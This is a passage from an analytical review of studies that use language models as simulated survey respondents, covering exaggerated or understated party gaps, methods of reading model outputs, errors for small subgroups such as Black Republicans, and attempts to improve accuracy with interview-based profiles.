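An ideology label can have the same effect as a party label. In *Ideology and Policy Preferences in Synthetic Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer labor policy questions as South Koreans of different ages, genders, education levels and ideologies. The profiles didn't mention party. The table gives the percentage who said raising the minimum wage had reduced employment. It also includes a regression that the researchers fitted to the real survey and used to assign each person one answer.

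| Ideology | GPT-4o | Survey | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 0% | 45.2% | 28.6% |
| Somewhat liberal | 28.1% | 47.5% | 39.5% |
| Moderate | 95.3% | 62.3% | 88.8% |
| Somewhat conservative | 100% | 75.4% | 94.5% |
| Very conservative | 100% | 87.8% | 95.9% |

About half of the very liberal Koreans in the survey said yes, but none of their simulated counterparts did. The survey included only 42 very liberal Koreans, so the true share who would say yes is uncertain, but it can't plausibly be near zero.

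Models may react too strongly to any politically relevant cue. Bang and colleagues showed simulated people news-style messages about subjects such as crime and health care, then asked about government spending on those subjects. The messages changed real people's answers by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, Qwen's by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.45. Even the order of the facts in a profile can matter. When Shor and colleagues shuffled the facts in 200 people's profiles 100 times, GPT-3.5's estimate of support for regulating carbon dioxide ranged from 63% to 72%. They didn't test whether putting party first or last made the difference.

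### Tuning toward the typical answer

The regression in the Korean table also exaggerated differences, even though it was fitted to the real answers and contained no stereotypes. It predicted that 89% of moderates would say yes, when 62% did, because giving each person their most likely answer removes most of the minority answers. Some party-line overfitting must therefore come from choosing the most likely answer, regardless of what a language model has learned about the parties.

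It can't explain the results for Qwen and Gemma, though. Bang and colleagues drew those models' answers at random from the models' probabilities. Draws from accurate probabilities would have reproduced the real party gap on average, but the simulated gap was 1.4 to 1.8 times as wide, so the probabilities themselves were too partisan.

Instruction tuning could be why simulated partisans follow the party line too closely. In the tests of 45 models described earlier, tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. A model trained to give the response evaluators prefer may learn to give the most recognisable Republican answer when asked to speak as a Republican.

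One of the experiments by Bang and colleagues fits this idea. They told the models that real people often hold mixed views and asked them not to answer as a typical member of a group. GPT-6.1-Sol's party gap fell from 2.23 to 1.65 times the real gap, but its within-party spread also fell, from 0.41 to 0.33 times the real spread. The instruction made the parties less extreme but didn't make their supporters more varied, so the models seem to have replaced one typical partisan with a milder one.

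To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers would have to give the same profiles to a base model and to the chatbot made from it, and draw the answers from both models' probabilities. If the base model's partisans were more varied and its party gap was closer to the real one, tuning would be a cause. If both models were equally partisan, the training text or the wording of the profiles would be more likely causes. Bang and colleagues tested only tuned models and report that no base versions were available.

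## Why other tests find party differences too small

Some tests have found that models understate party differences, the opposite of party-line overfitting. In June 2026, Verasight reported that its simulated Democrats were not far enough to the left and its simulated Republicans not far enough to the right. Bang and colleagues, who used models from the same year, found party gaps 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the real ones. Both results can be correct, because the researchers built their profiles differently, read the models' answers differently and asked about different subjects.

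### Verasight's digital twins

Verasight tested "digital twins", a commercial name for simulated respondents. It began with 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey that records age, race, education, income and location but not politics. It then used statistical models, fitted to about 15,000 interviews from its own polls, to assign each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their finances and a main source of news. Verasight gave each profile to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which produced a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions, none about climate. Verasight averaged these probabilities and compared them with the answers in its polls.

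| Group | Average error |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 points |
| Democrats | 13.8 points |
| Republicans | 11.7 points |
| Independents | 10.4 points |

The topline error is smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The simulated party gap could be at most about 25 points too narrow on a typical answer, and only if every error for Democrats and Republicans pointed toward the middle.

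Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 left the average error for party groups at about 11 points. Yet some overall results were very accurate, with errors of 2.1 points for approval of Donald Trump and 1.8 points for which party's candidate people would choose for Congress.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations do badly. But it published its full prompt and question wording, which lets readers check whether something other than the language model made the party differences too small.

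### Profiles with mismatched politics

Verasight was surprised that predictions shifted toward an even split for parties but not for other groups with lopsided opinions, such as Black voters, young people and college graduates. The way Verasight assigned politics to people may explain this.

Real people's party and vote are closely related, but Verasight predicted each with a separate model that used only demographics and location. Unless another step kept the predictions consistent, many simulated Democrats would have been Trump voters or conservatives.

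Suppose there are two demographic groups of equal size. In one, 70% of people are Democrats and the rest are Republicans, and in the other the shares are reversed. Everyone votes for their own party. If a program draws each person's vote without looking at their party, a Democrat in the first group has a 70% chance of a Harris vote and a Democrat in the second has a 30% chance. The share of all simulated Democrats with a Harris vote is then

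0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

when it should be 100%. But each demographic group still has the right share of Harris voters, 70% and 30%. A language model that took these profiles at face value would therefore make the parties too similar and get the demographic groups right, which is the pattern Verasight found.

Verasight estimated that assigning the political facts caused 3.6 points of the 6.6-point topline error and that the language model caused the other 3.0. However, it calculated the 3.6 by checking the national total for each fact, and those totals can be right even when the combinations of facts are wrong. The language model's share of the error within parties could therefore be much smaller than this calculation implies.

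The prompt may also have narrowed the gap by telling GPT-5.4 that "don't know" should get 18% to 35% on less familiar policy questions. If 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans with an opinion support a policy, the gap is 60 points. If a quarter of each party doesn't know, support falls to 60% and 15%, and the gap falls to 45 points. Real people also say "don't know", so this makes the gap too small only if the model gave that answer more often than people do. The same prompt told GPT-5.4 to start its reasoning from party and ideology, which should have widened the gap.

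In another version, Verasight added current news and an estimate of national opinion to each profile. GPT-5.4 used the national estimate as a guide to each person's answer, and the simulated people became more alike.

### Four ways to read an answer

How researchers turn a model's output into a survey result can make the same model look too partisan or not partisan enough. Suppose a model simulates 100 Republicans who share one profile and 100 Democrats who share another. Asked whether humans are causing most global warming, it gives "no" a 70% probability for the Republican profile and 20% for the Democratic one.

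If a model gives each of 100 Republicans a 70% chance of saying no and each of 100 Democrats a 20% chance, taking the most likely answer makes every Republican say no and every Democrat say yes. Drawing each person's answer at random from those probabilities gives about 70 Republicans and 20 Democrats who say no, but the counts change from run to run. The standard deviation for the Republicans is √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6. Averaging the probabilities gives exactly 70% and 20%.

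Researchers can also ask the model to write a percentage. The model generates this number as text, so it doesn't have to match the probability the model gives to the word "no". In this example, the model writes 60% for the Republican profile and 30% for the Democratic one.

| Method | Republicans who say no | Democrats who say no | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
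| One random draw each (a possible run) | 74% | 17% | 57 points |
| Average of the model's probabilities | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Percentage the model writes down | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

If the real gap is 40 points, the model exaggerates it by the first three methods and understates it by the last.

Taking only the most likely answer can also erase a gap when most people in both groups give the same answer. Most liberal Democrats and most conservative Republicans support regulating carbon dioxide, so this method would show 100% support in both groups, though their actual support differs by 38 points.

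This helps to explain why some researchers describe simulated people as too extreme and others describe simulated groups as too similar. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 profiles with sex, race, education and religion but not party, and found that the models' answers about unauthorized immigrants varied far too little. Group differences have to be small when most profiles produce the same answer, and Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which simulated groups differed much less than real groups did.

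### Models that can describe a split but not reproduce it

Drawing answers at random gives the right group result only if the model's probabilities are right. Jang, Kim and Lee showed in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026) that these probabilities are often wrong, even when the prompt contains the correct percentages.

In one test, researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate requests. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. The description was easy because the numbers were in the prompt, but the model still couldn't vary its answers to match them.

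Users can make a model's answers more varied by raising a setting called temperature. If the model's internal scores for two answers differ by g, the odds between them at temperature T are

odds = e^(g/T)

In the 70/30 test, g was 14.75, so at the usual temperature of 1 the odds in favor of A were about 2.5 million to one. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

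Jang and colleagues also tried eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time, including some that pointed out the problem or told the model to reason step by step. They measured the results with total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of percentages are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Across five targets, the distance averaged 0.43 to 0.52 for these eight prompts, compared with 0.03 for two prompts that asked for the whole distribution at once.

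They then tested real opinions with 100 questions from Pew surveys and 100 profiles that included party. On a subset of the questions, they had GPT-4o answer 50 times for each combination of profile and question. In 57% of combinations, it gave the same answer every time. Over all 100 questions, the simulated people's answers had an average distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. When GPT-4o was instead asked once per question to estimate how the public answered, the distance fell to 0.22. This shows that the model had better information about the public than its simulated answers reflected. Because the second method used no profiles, it doesn't show whether the model could describe each party accurately.

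Instruction tuning seems to be a large part of the cause. Jang and colleagues gave three base models and their instruction-tuned versions artificial targets like the 70/30 split. After tuning, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. In a fourth family, OLMo, it rose after every stage of tuning. More training without instructions did not have this effect on Qwen. These results support the idea that tuning makes supporters of the same party too alike, but they don't show that it widens the gap between parties, because the targets were numbers, letters and coin flips.

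The problem also varies between models. Given a 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 77% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. Drawing answers at random could therefore work acceptably well with one model but give the same results as taking the most likely answer with another.

Jang and colleagues found that the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans had the right direction on 16 of the 25 Pew questions they checked, when guessing would get about 12 or 13. When they varied the question wording and the order of the answer options from one simulated person to the next, the number rose to 19, and the average distance from Pew's results on all 100 questions fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The counts cover only the direction of the gaps, so they don't show whether the gaps were too wide or too narrow.

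### Comparing reading methods on the same groups

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had already compared ways of reading a model's answers, using the same groups, which included Democrats and Republicans. The questions covered politics, international issues and interest in books. The table shows GPT-4's average distance from the real answers.

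| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Percentages the model writes down | 0.229 |
| Probabilities, after adjusting the temperature | 0.273 |
| A list of 30 answers written in one reply | 0.278 |
| An even split across the options | 0.363 |
| Probabilities, unadjusted | 0.550 |

GPT-4's unadjusted probabilities were much less accurate than an even split, but adjusting the temperature halved their error. The probabilities therefore contained useful information but were far too extreme.

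Describing a group to the models still produced stereotypes. On average, the five models tested gave simulated Democrats a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a given book, when the real figure was 12%. Showing the models how the group had answered five similar questions greatly reduced the exaggeration.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, ran the largest comparison of methods for getting survey answers from models, testing eight methods on ten open models with 32 million simulated answers to four surveys from the United States and Germany. Making the model choose one of the permitted answers generally predicted individuals best, while having it write out a distribution over the answers for each person generally matched group results best. Written distributions brought group results closer to the survey than single choices did, by about 0.07 in total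 variation distance on the 2016 American vote but only 0.01 on the 2025 German vote. Having the model reason before answering didn't consistently help.

These studies give strong evidence that the reading method affects accuracy. But they average errors across all groups, so they don't show whether the party gaps were too wide or too narrow.

### The order of facts in a profile

Two studies can also get different results by listing the same facts in different orders. When Shor and colleagues shuffled the facts they gave GPT-3.5, the gap between its highest and lowest estimates of support ranged from 5.9 points, for adding border patrols, to 19.9 points, for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. The gap was 7 to 10 points for the five questions on climate, energy and the environment.

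These figures compare the two most extreme of 100 runs, so they exaggerate how much a typical change of order matters. For regulating carbon dioxide, the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so two random orders would typically differ by about 2 points. For the abortion question, the difference would be 4 or 5 points. Some of this variation could also be ordinary randomness in GPT-3.5's answers, which repeated runs with a fixed order would reveal.

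Differences of this size can't explain the contradiction on their own. But moving party to the end of the profile could have shifted Democrats and Republicans by larger amounts in opposite directions, which would leave the overall result nearly unchanged.

### Which differences between the studies matter

| Test | Party in the profile | Reading method | Simulated party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues, Qwen and Gemma | The person's real party | Random draw | Too wide |
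| Bang and colleagues, GPT-6.1-Sol | The person's real party | One answer | Too wide |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, GPT-4o | The only personal fact except being an American consumer | Average of probabilities | Too wide |
| Verasight, GPT-5.4 | Estimated from demographics | Percentages the model writes down | Too narrow |

Mismatched profiles are probably the main reason for Verasight's narrow gaps, because they explain why the parties moved toward the middle when the demographic groups didn't. In the tests that found wide gaps, each profile either gave a real person's actual party or included almost no other facts, so other political facts couldn't contradict the party.

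Asking GPT-5.4 for percentages and averaging them probably contributed to the small party differences, because the model may have given percentages too far from 0 or 100 for people whose answers were nearly certain. Verasight's Senate test also averaged individual probabilities and understated the differences between groups, though it built its profiles differently. But averaging doesn't always narrow the gap. Lira Luttges and colleagues also averaged probabilities and got a gap more than three times too wide.

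The size of the real party gap, which varies by topic, limits how far a simulation can overstate or understate it. Because a gap cannot exceed 100 points, a real gap of 30 points can more than triple in a simulation, while one of 80 points can grow by only a quarter but can shrink a great deal. Bang and colleagues mostly asked about policies on which party explained little of the variation in people's answers. Verasight's questions included approval of Trump and of the January 6 pardons, which divide the parties sharply. The 54-point gap over whether humans are causing global warming falls between these cases, so a simulation could nearly double it or mostly erase it.

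Another Verasight test appears to add evidence that simulations pull answers toward the middle. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, had GPT-5.2 give single answers as 2,000 real people, with their party and 2024 vote in the profiles. They compared the simulated and real percentages for 305 answer options and found a slope of 0.82, meaning that a 10-point difference between two real percentages corresponded to a simulated difference of about 8 points. They concluded that the model makes extreme percentages too moderate. However,

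slope = correlation × (spread of simulated percentages / spread of real percentages)

If the correlation were 0.7, a slope of 0.82 would mean the simulated percentages were 17% more spread out than the real ones. An inaccurate simulation can therefore have a slope below 1 even when its answers are too extreme. The slope also describes the public as a whole, so it doesn't directly measure differences between parties.

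Averaging over models explains little. Verasight's main results come from GPT-5.4 alone, and combining GPT with Claude left its overall error essentially unchanged.

### What a controlled comparison would need

A fair test would take real people whose party, ideology and past vote are known, and give their profiles to the same model with the same questions. Changing one thing at a time, researchers could compare profiles that contain the real political facts with profiles whose political facts are estimated separately from demographics, and with profiles that leave party out. For each version, they would put the facts in random order and read the answers in all four ways. Some questions should divide the parties sharply and others barely, with several about climate in each set.

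The results would have to include the spread within each party, as well as each party's simulated and real percentages, so that readers could see the direction of every error. Splitting the real sample in half, as Bang and colleagues did, would show how much of a difference is due to chance.

Researchers could do part of this with data they already have. Verasight knows the real party, ideology and vote of its 15,000 poll respondents, so it could give those profiles to GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. If the gaps were still too narrow, mismatched profiles would not be the cause. Ahnert and colleagues could calculate the party gap for all eight reading methods from the answers they collected about the 2016 American election.

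## Small subgroups and people who differ from their party

An ordinary national survey includes enough Democrats and Republicans to check roughly how accurate a simulation of each party is. It includes far fewer members of smaller groups, such as Black Republicans or very conservative Hispanic women. Supporters of simulated respondents often say simulation is most useful for such groups, because real surveys reach so few of their members. But that shortage also makes it hard to tell whether the simulation is accurate.

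### Why a small group is hard to simulate

A small group usually produces less text than a large one, so a model has less to learn from. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that online text rarely states its author's race, gender or disability. When a text does mention such a trait, the writer may well be an outsider describing the group. A model told to answer as a member may therefore repeat what outsiders think of the group.

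One study tested whether language models simulating members of a group answer more like real members or like outsiders imitating them. It asked 3,200 Americans open-ended questions, which they answered either as themselves or as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 then answered as members of 16 groups. When the models simulated people with impaired vision, their answers about what life is like for that group were closer to outsiders' imitations than to real members' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. On political questions, this happened in 27 of 48 comparisons. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

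White people had the worst result on the first question, at 23 of 24, even though they are a large group. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because white people seldom mention their own race, while other people do. If so, having a lot of text about a group doesn't guarantee accuracy when outsiders wrote most of it. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants.

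Training also rewards a model for predicting the more likely text, which favors a group's most common views. In a study of 16 groups based on race, gender, age and disability, all four models tested gave less varied answers than real members of the same group on nearly every measure. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, led GPT-4 to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. None of these groups was a political party, so the study doesn't show how well models represent people who disagree with their party.

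An earlier study also found poor matches for larger groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. When the models weren't given a profile, every one of the 60 groups matched the public more closely than any model did. All the models were poor matches for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. OpenAI had hired almost nobody over 65 to rate its models' responses, which may be part of the reason.

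Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly, and by about the same amount for most groups, so the models still matched the same groups less well. One model, text-davinci-003, typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, and its answers came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. These models are several generations old, but this is an early example of a simulation replacing a group's range of views with those of its typical member.

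Small groups also tend to combine traits that suggest different views. Most Black Americans are Democrats, so a Black Republican's race and party strongly suggest conflicting answers. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) gives an example of a model handling such a conflict badly. A man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. The model's answer for him was "strongly disagree", with the explanation that he valued education equally for both despite the norms he grew up with.

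The same study had models write separate claims based on different traits in a profile. Over five attempts, the models produced differing claims for all the questions about religion and 60% of those about gender, but for only 15% of those about politics. A model is unlikely to predict who holds an opposing political view if it can't produce that view.

### Why a small group is hard to check

For a percentage p from a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

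margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 2021 survey that Shor and colleagues used included 121 Black Republicans among its 17,673 respondents. If half of those 121 support a policy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.5 / √121, or 8.9 points, so support among all Black Republicans could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 59%. Weighting the sample usually widens this range.

Sampling error also makes a simulation look less accurate than it is. Even a simulation that gave the true percentage for the whole group would differ from the survey result by an average of about 0.4 times the survey's margin of error.

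| People in the group | Margin of error | Average apparent error of a perfect simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37 points | 15 points |
| 105 | 9.6 points | 3.9 points |
| 121 | 8.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,068 | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |

A survey of 1,000 people would include about seven Black Republicans. To measure their opinions to within 3 percentage points without sampling them separately, a pollster would have to interview about 156,000 people. Shor and colleagues note that multilevel regression and post-stratification can help with small groups, but the method depends on assumptions that may not always hold.

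Sampling error explains only part of the poor results for subgroups. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) reports that in Verasight's first test, synthetic estimates of Donald Trump's approval rating were off by about 4 points overall but by more than 10 points on average for subgroups. The survey had 1,500 respondents, so for a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, sampling error alone would produce an average difference of only about 3 points.

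### Climate opinions of 978 Americans

The most detailed study of small groups and climate is *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*. The December 2025 version, by Sola Kim and colleagues, uses data from 978 people in the December 2024 wave of the Yale and George Mason climate survey. Each person's profile gave their age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, region and whether they were religious, but included no climate-related variables.

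Six models answered 20 climate questions as each person. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the others were the small open models Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. For each question, the researchers subtracted the person's real answer from the simulated one. A positive difference means the model overstated the person's concern about climate change or support for climate policy.

Across the 20 questions, the simulated answers had 28% less variance than the real ones. This figure pools all six models, so it includes variance from disagreements between models. The standard deviations that Kim and colleagues list for each model imply that a typical model's answers had about 43% less variance than people's. The reduction was about 21% for GPT-5 and 79% for Llama 3. When asked whether global warming is happening, Llama 3 gave the same answer, apparently "yes", for all 977 people.

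Temperature settings probably contributed to the variation in GPT-5's answers. Five of the models ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time. GPT-5 can't be set to 0, so it ran at 1. The tables also list some answers of 5 or 6 to questions with only three or four options, which may have made GPT-5's answers look more varied than they were.

Regulating carbon dioxide was the only question on which the pooled answers varied more than real people's answers, by 14%. It was also one of the few questions on which the models underestimated average support. The models would make both errors if they exaggerated how many Republicans oppose regulation.

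In general, the models made the least concerned groups too concerned and the most concerned groups not concerned enough. Simulated answers were more uniform than real ones, but their differences followed the traits in the profiles more closely. After allowing for differences between questions and models, traits such as ideology, race and gender explained 38% of the variation in simulated answers and 23% in real answers.

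*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that simulations exaggerated the link between politics and opinion much more on other subjects. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. A simulation with such strong links can include very few people whose opinions don't fit their politics.

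### Concern among women and men

The models predicted that among white, Hispanic and Black Americans, women are more concerned about climate change than men. In the survey, this was true of white and Hispanic Americans, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men.

A simple formula shows the mistake:

concern = a + b × (woman) + c × (Black)

With this formula, the difference between women and men is b in every racial group. To match the survey, the formula would need another term, d × (woman and Black), with a negative d large enough to outweigh b. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one trait depends on another. Checking only gender or only race would not reveal the error.

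The survey included only 105 Black people, so the evidence for this pattern is limited. If about half of them were women, the answers of Black men and Black women to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by about 19 points for sampling error to be an unlikely explanation. Twenty questions give more information than one, but much less than twenty times as much, because someone who is worried about global warming tends to give concerned answers to all of them.

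On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' error was 0.042 higher for Black women than for Black men, with a standard error of 0.021, which only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. There is stronger evidence that this gap between women and men differs between Black and white respondents, by 0.073 with a standard error of 0.023. Kim and colleagues describe their results as exploratory because they tested many differences without correcting for the number of tests.

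Across all races, women were more concerned than men by 0.043 in the survey and 0.021 in the simulations. All six models understated the difference, but Kim and colleagues compared them all with the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be. If the survey happened to include unusually concerned women, every model would appear to underestimate women's concern.

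### Very conservative people

The next table shows how far each ideological group's answers were from those of moderates who were otherwise similar.

| Ideology | Real answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | +0.115 | +0.097 |
| Liberal | +0.091 | +0.061 |
| Conservative | −0.121 | −0.111 |
| Very conservative | −0.177 | −0.254 |

The models moved the first three groups toward moderates, as they generally do, but moved very conservative people further away. This made the gap between very liberal and very conservative people about a fifth wider in the simulated answers than in reality, even though the simulated answers varied less overall.

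The error for very conservative people also depended on race. The average gap between the predictions and this group's real answers, without using moderates as a comparison, was −0.011 for white people and −0.155 for Black people. For very conservative Black men it was −0.19, the largest underestimate Kim and colleagues found for any group. The published variances fit a scale on which neighboring answers are 0.2 apart, so −0.19 is almost a full step, such as from "somewhat worried" to "not very worried".

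The label "conservative" may predict a Black person's climate opinions less well than a white person's. Very conservative people were further below moderates of the same race in the simulations than in the survey, by 0.065 among white people and 0.203 among Black people. If the models lowered concern by 0.254 for everyone labeled very conservative, the real drop would have been about 0.19 among white people but only about 0.05 among Black people. This would resemble the pattern in voting, where the label is also less predictive for Black Americans.

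However, this group must have been very small. The survey included 89 very conservative people and 105 Black people. If Black respondents were as likely as everyone else to be very conservative, about ten people were both. The average gap was −0.19 for the men, +0.05 for the women and −0.155 for the two together, which requires about six men for every woman. The figure for very conservative Black women could therefore come from one or two people, and the usual tests of statistical significance are unreliable with so few. Among very conservative Hispanic people, the gap was +0.10 for men and −0.14 for women, but that group must have been small too.

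The models also erred in opposite directions on conservatives in general. Relative to its error for moderates, Llama 3 overestimated conservatives' concern by 0.075, while GPT-5 underestimated it by 0.027, so averaging the two models would hide both errors. Llama 3's error is partly due to how little its answers varied. A model that gives nearly everyone the same fairly concerned answer will overestimate concern among conservatives, whatever it has learned about them. GPT-5's answers varied more and somewhat exaggerated the difference between conservatives and moderates.

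### Why two studies disagree about Black Americans

Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4 underestimated how many Black Americans believe global warming is happening. Kim and colleagues found that models overestimated Black Americans' concern. The error was 0.030 higher for Black people than for similar white people.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the share of women in the sample, because the models overestimated Black women and underestimated Black men. This can't explain much of the reversal. The errors for Black women and men differed by 0.042, so going from a sample that is half women to one with none would lower the average error by only 0.021, which would leave an overestimate of about 0.009.

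The profiles are a more likely explanation. Kim and colleagues repeated their test with less and less information about each person.

| Profile | Error for Black people minus error for white people |
|---|---|
| All traits | +0.148 |
| Without political views | −0.020 |
| Also without region | −0.010 |
| Also without education | +0.003 |
| Race only | −0.076 |

These numbers seem to be in answer steps rather than on the 0-to-1 scale, since 0.148 is about five times the 0.030 found earlier. They can still be compared with each other. The direction of the error changed even though the models and questions stayed the same. The shorter profiles were tested on samples of 100 people, and each sample had only about ten Black respondents, so the small differences in the middle of the table mean little.

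Party-line overfitting could explain why political information raised the error for Black people. The profiles stated each person's party. If the models gave all Democrats their party's usual climate views, they would overestimate concern among Black Democrats who don't share those views. Black Americans are more likely to be Democrats than white Americans with the same ideology, and the regression that produced the 0.030 adjusted for ideology but not party, so this error could appear as a racial difference. Consistent with this explanation, the excess error for Black people was larger among liberals than among moderates.

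Lee and colleagues' underestimate seems to have appeared only after they added issue covariates to the profiles. Together, the two studies suggest that party can raise a model's estimate for Black Americans and issue covariates can lower it.

The choice of models may also have contributed. The two studies had no models in common, and the six models in the newer study all erred in the same direction only for gender. The questions are a less likely cause, because Lee and colleagues found underestimates for both belief and worry, and the newer study included both questions among its 20. Still, an average over 20 questions could hide an underestimate on those two.

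Kim and colleagues could test most of this with the data they already have. Their survey asked people how often they discuss global warming and what they think scientists believe about it. The researchers could add those two answers to the profiles and report the errors for belief and worry separately to see whether the underestimate returns.

### Black Republicans

Shor and colleagues write in their draft that performance "deteriorates substantially for less common groups", such as Black Republicans. The draft's section on rare profiles contains only a table of GPT-3.5's errors on the 30 policy questions. The last column below shows how often the simulation correctly predicted which side of an issue the majority of a group took.

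| Group | People | Average error | Majority side correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 points | 80% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 50% |
| All Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 points | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 90% |
| All independents | 5,168 | 16.7 points | 70% |
| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 points | 83% |

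GPT-3.5's average error was large for both Black Republicans and all Republicans, though slightly smaller for Black Republicans. But the model identified the majority side on only 15 of the 30 issues for Black Republicans, no better than chance, compared with 24 for all Republicans.

Both results are possible if Black Republicans are more evenly divided. A 27-point error that lowers estimated support from 85% to 58% leaves the majority on the same side, but one that lowers it from 60% to 33% reverses the majority. Sampling error also makes predictions harder to score when a group is closely divided. If 55% of all Black Republicans supported a policy, a random sample of 121 would show a majority against it about 13% of the time.

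Which measure matters more depends on how the simulation is used. A campaign could not have used this one to learn whether Black Republicans support a policy. But a researcher comparing levels of support would have been misled about as badly on Republicans in general as on Black Republicans.

Group size doesn't predict the average errors in the table well. There were about nine times as many Republicans as Black independents, but the error for Republicans was more than 10 points larger. In the 2026 Senate forecasts, young voters and pure independents had some of the largest errors, though neither group is especially rare. The errors seem to depend at least as much on what a person's party implies about their opinions, and whether the model exaggerates it, as on how many similar people there are.

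The table covers one old model and only one group of fewer than 500 people, so it can't support a general claim about rare groups. The same survey could provide a better test because its more than 17,000 respondents should include enough liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats to measure their opinions with much smaller margins of error than those for Black Republicans. Testing a current model on them and on typical members of their parties would show whether people who differ from their party are harder to simulate even when the survey includes many of them.

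## Attempts to improve accuracy: more information, training on surveys and calibration

A short profile leaves out most of what makes one person's opinions differ from another's, and a better model can't supply the missing information. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 Americans answering a general survey. They have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from 2026. Given only each person's demographic profile, the model got 60.4% of the answers right, compared with 59.3% for giving everyone the most common answer.

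Hu and colleagues found that larger models generally predicted groups' answers better, but that extra time to reason didn't help. Other researchers have put much more information into the profiles, trained models on survey answers, or adjusted simulated answers to match real results. All three approaches need data from real people, which limits how much money they can save.

### Profiles built from two-hour interviews

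In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewed each of Park and colleagues' participants for about two hours. It asked about their life stories and their views on society, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then took the core of the General Social Survey, and took it again two weeks later. The researchers removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, which left 150, and always hid the answer the model had to predict.

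| What Claude Opus 5.5 received | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column divides each score by 79.5%, the rate at which people matched their own answers, because a simulation can hardly be expected to do better. An earlier version of the study put the interview-based simulations at 85% on this measure, a figure that *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still quotes. These percentages overstate how much the simulations add, since always giving the most common answer would score 75%. Before the division, that rule scores 20 points below people's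 own consistency. The demographic profile gained about 1 of those points, the interview 10, and the interview and survey answers together 13.5.

Simulations with richer profiles also exaggerated the differences between political groups less. The average correlation between answers and ideology was 0.57 in the demographic simulation, 0.38 in the simulation with interviews and survey answers, and 0.26 among the real participants. The spread of the simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the real spread.

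Accuracy also became more even across ideological groups. The gap between the groups that the model predicted best and worst fell from 7.9 points to 5.2. There was also a 5.2-point gap in how consistently people in these groups answered. Interviews alone reduced the accuracy gap only to 6.9 points, a reduction that could be due to chance.

Some of the improvement came from clues close to the answer, like the issue covariates in the climate study. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and evidence from which to infer it for about four in ten. A much shorter interview might be enough. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, and about three-quarters of the gain over the demographic profile remained. However, a random fifth of a long interview may cover more subjects than a short interview would.

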